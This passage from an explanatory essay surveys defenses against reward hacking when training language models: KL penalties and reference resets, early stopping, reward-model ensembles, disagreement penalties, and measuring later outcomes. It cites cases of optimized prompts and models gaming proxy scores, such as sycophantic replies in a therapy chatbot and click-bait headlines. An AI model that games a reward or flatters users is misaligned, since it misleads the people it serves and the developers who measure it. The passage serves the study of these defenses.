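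None of these corrections would show whether people who return to Ash feel better. When the score is a poor proxy, the most common defense is to limit how strongly training optimizes for it, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a flawed reward but doesn't repair the reward.

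The penalty also holds back useful changes. By the earlier formula for DPO, if a feature wins 56% of its pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers its multiplier from 11 to 3.3, whether the feature is a clear description or an empty tease. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a math model until just before its validation results declined, then continued training with a penalty for moving away from that version. When β was raised to 1, learning stalled.

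One way to allow more progress is to update the model from which the penalty measures drift. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the original model in the penalty with the current one, usually every 200 training steps, worked better than a penalty that was weaker from the start or weakened gradually. Longer intervals worked better still, but 400 steps required too much computing. Resets let the model drift far from where it began, so they would be riskier with a reward based on clicks. In the Yale headline experiment, even the ordinary limit on drift failed to keep "shocking" out of the headlines, and adding tested reasons to the prompt did more.

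Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier version, before the real outcome gets worse. It requires measuring that outcome separately from the reward, and it gives up whatever the model might still have learned. Zhu and colleagues found that it helped on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps. With one of their search methods, accuracy on a validation set fell sharply in later rounds while accuracy on the training tasks kept rising. That method's prompts with the best validation scores solved 79.8% of the separate test tasks, more than prompts from any other method.

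Picking the best version this way reintroduces the winner's curse. The validation set had only 57 tasks, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of many such scores is probably too high. Zhu and colleagues avoided reporting an inflated score by using the separate test tasks for their results. A program can check whether an AppWorld task succeeded, but people would have to judge whether a headline served its readers, much as Meta had people compare its ads. The headline-writing studies described earlier don't report choosing a stopping point this way.

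### Using several reward models

Another defense is to score each text with several reward models, called an ensemble, and average the scores. A text that fools one model may not fool the others. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If *J* models are equally noisy and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

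independent models. In tests by Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, four models were worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8. The real figure may be somewhat better, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against the scores of yet another model, and a mistake by that model looks like a mistake that all the others share.

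In another experiment, reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The answers came from a small language model that was usually wrong, and only 44 of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer to 12 of those 44 problems, while the single model that had done best on other problems got 9. Compared with a typical single model, the average of five improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality more clearly than it improved the choice, much as shrinkage does for headlines.

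Some developers go further and lower a text's score when the models disagree about it. The usual rules are to take the lowest score or to subtract a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules and plain averaging are all versions or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\text{average of } e^{-r/\beta}\right)$$

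In their version, β is the same number as in the KL penalty. A very large β gives the plain average, and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the average minus variance/(2β).

The variance rule can go badly wrong when the scores don't follow a normal curve. Suppose eight models give a text 1 point and two give it −1, so the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. At β = 0.1, the full formula gives −0.84, but the variance rule gives −2.6, far below the lowest score any model gave. With only five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments. In Afrin and Shihab's test, subtracting a penalty for disagreement or taking the lowest score found 13 correct answers instead of 12, which is no evidence of an advantage.

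No such penalty can detect a mistake that every model makes. If all the reward models learned from Upworthy's clicks and all overrate teasing headlines by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if those headlines really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the scores alone can separate the two cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality.

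Ensembles also take more computation to train or run. In versions that need less computation, the members share one large model and differ only in small added parts, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). *UMM-RM* (2025) cites evidence that one kind of added part, LoRA, protects better against reward hacking than simpler kinds. But models that share most of their parts probably make more of the same mistakes. Earlier research that Afrin and Shihab summarize found that ensembles help more when their members differ before reward training begins. None of the headline-writing studies described earlier reports using an ensemble or a penalty for disagreement.

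### Measuring what happens later

Developers can also replace the proxy with something closer to the goal, as Upworthy tried with attention minutes. This is the most direct repair, but later outcomes are often rarer and therefore noisier. If one in ten people who click a headline also shares the story, an average Upworthy arm would have about five shares instead of 54 clicks. The noise would rise from 14% to 43% of the rate, and the publisher would need ten times as many readers to bring it back to 14%.

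Measuring later outcomes also takes time. Slingshot AI chose next-day returns over a standard depression questionnaire because people tire of surveys, and those who stop answering may differ from those who continue. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which people who used Ash more also improved more. Returning is therefore a plausible proxy for improvement, but people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using an app.

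The company therefore added a second check. In the fourth round, a prompt that asked for shorter replies had an acceptable effect on returns, but an automatic detector found sycophancy in 13.8% of its messages, against 2.7% for the current prompt, so the company's rules barred it from winning. A check like this can mean giving up some of the measured gain, and it catches only problems that somebody thought to look for. But it doesn't always conflict with the main score. One of the two convincing gains, 5.1% in the fifth round, came from a prompt that told Ash to be honest rather than agreeable.

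### Collecting fresh reactions during training

Developers can also retrain a reward model on fresh human reactions. SAGE does something similar without a reward model. Each round starts with conversations from the latest version of the chatbot and ends with a test on real users.

Using new conversations in every round also helps against overfitting, because it is harder for a prompt to succeed by fitting old ones. On FiNER, a benchmark of financial terms with a fixed training set, SAGE's agents kept adding rules to the prompt until it reached about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They had the highest training accuracy of the three search methods but scored 76.5% on new examples, compared with 77.5% for the simplest method.

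The agents' work cost about \$66 and took an hour per round, so the 48-hour test was the main limit on speed. Each round also exposed some users to a prompt that might be worse, so clinicians reviewed the candidates first. Collecting new reactions won't correct a chatbot's flattery if flattery is why people return to it.

A publisher could use the same approach by testing a tuned model's headlines on readers and adding the results to the training data before the next round. Wang and colleagues, and Loghmani, instead trained their headline-writing models on test results that Upworthy stopped collecting in 2015, so the training could not account for readers starting to ignore the word "shocking" once it became common.
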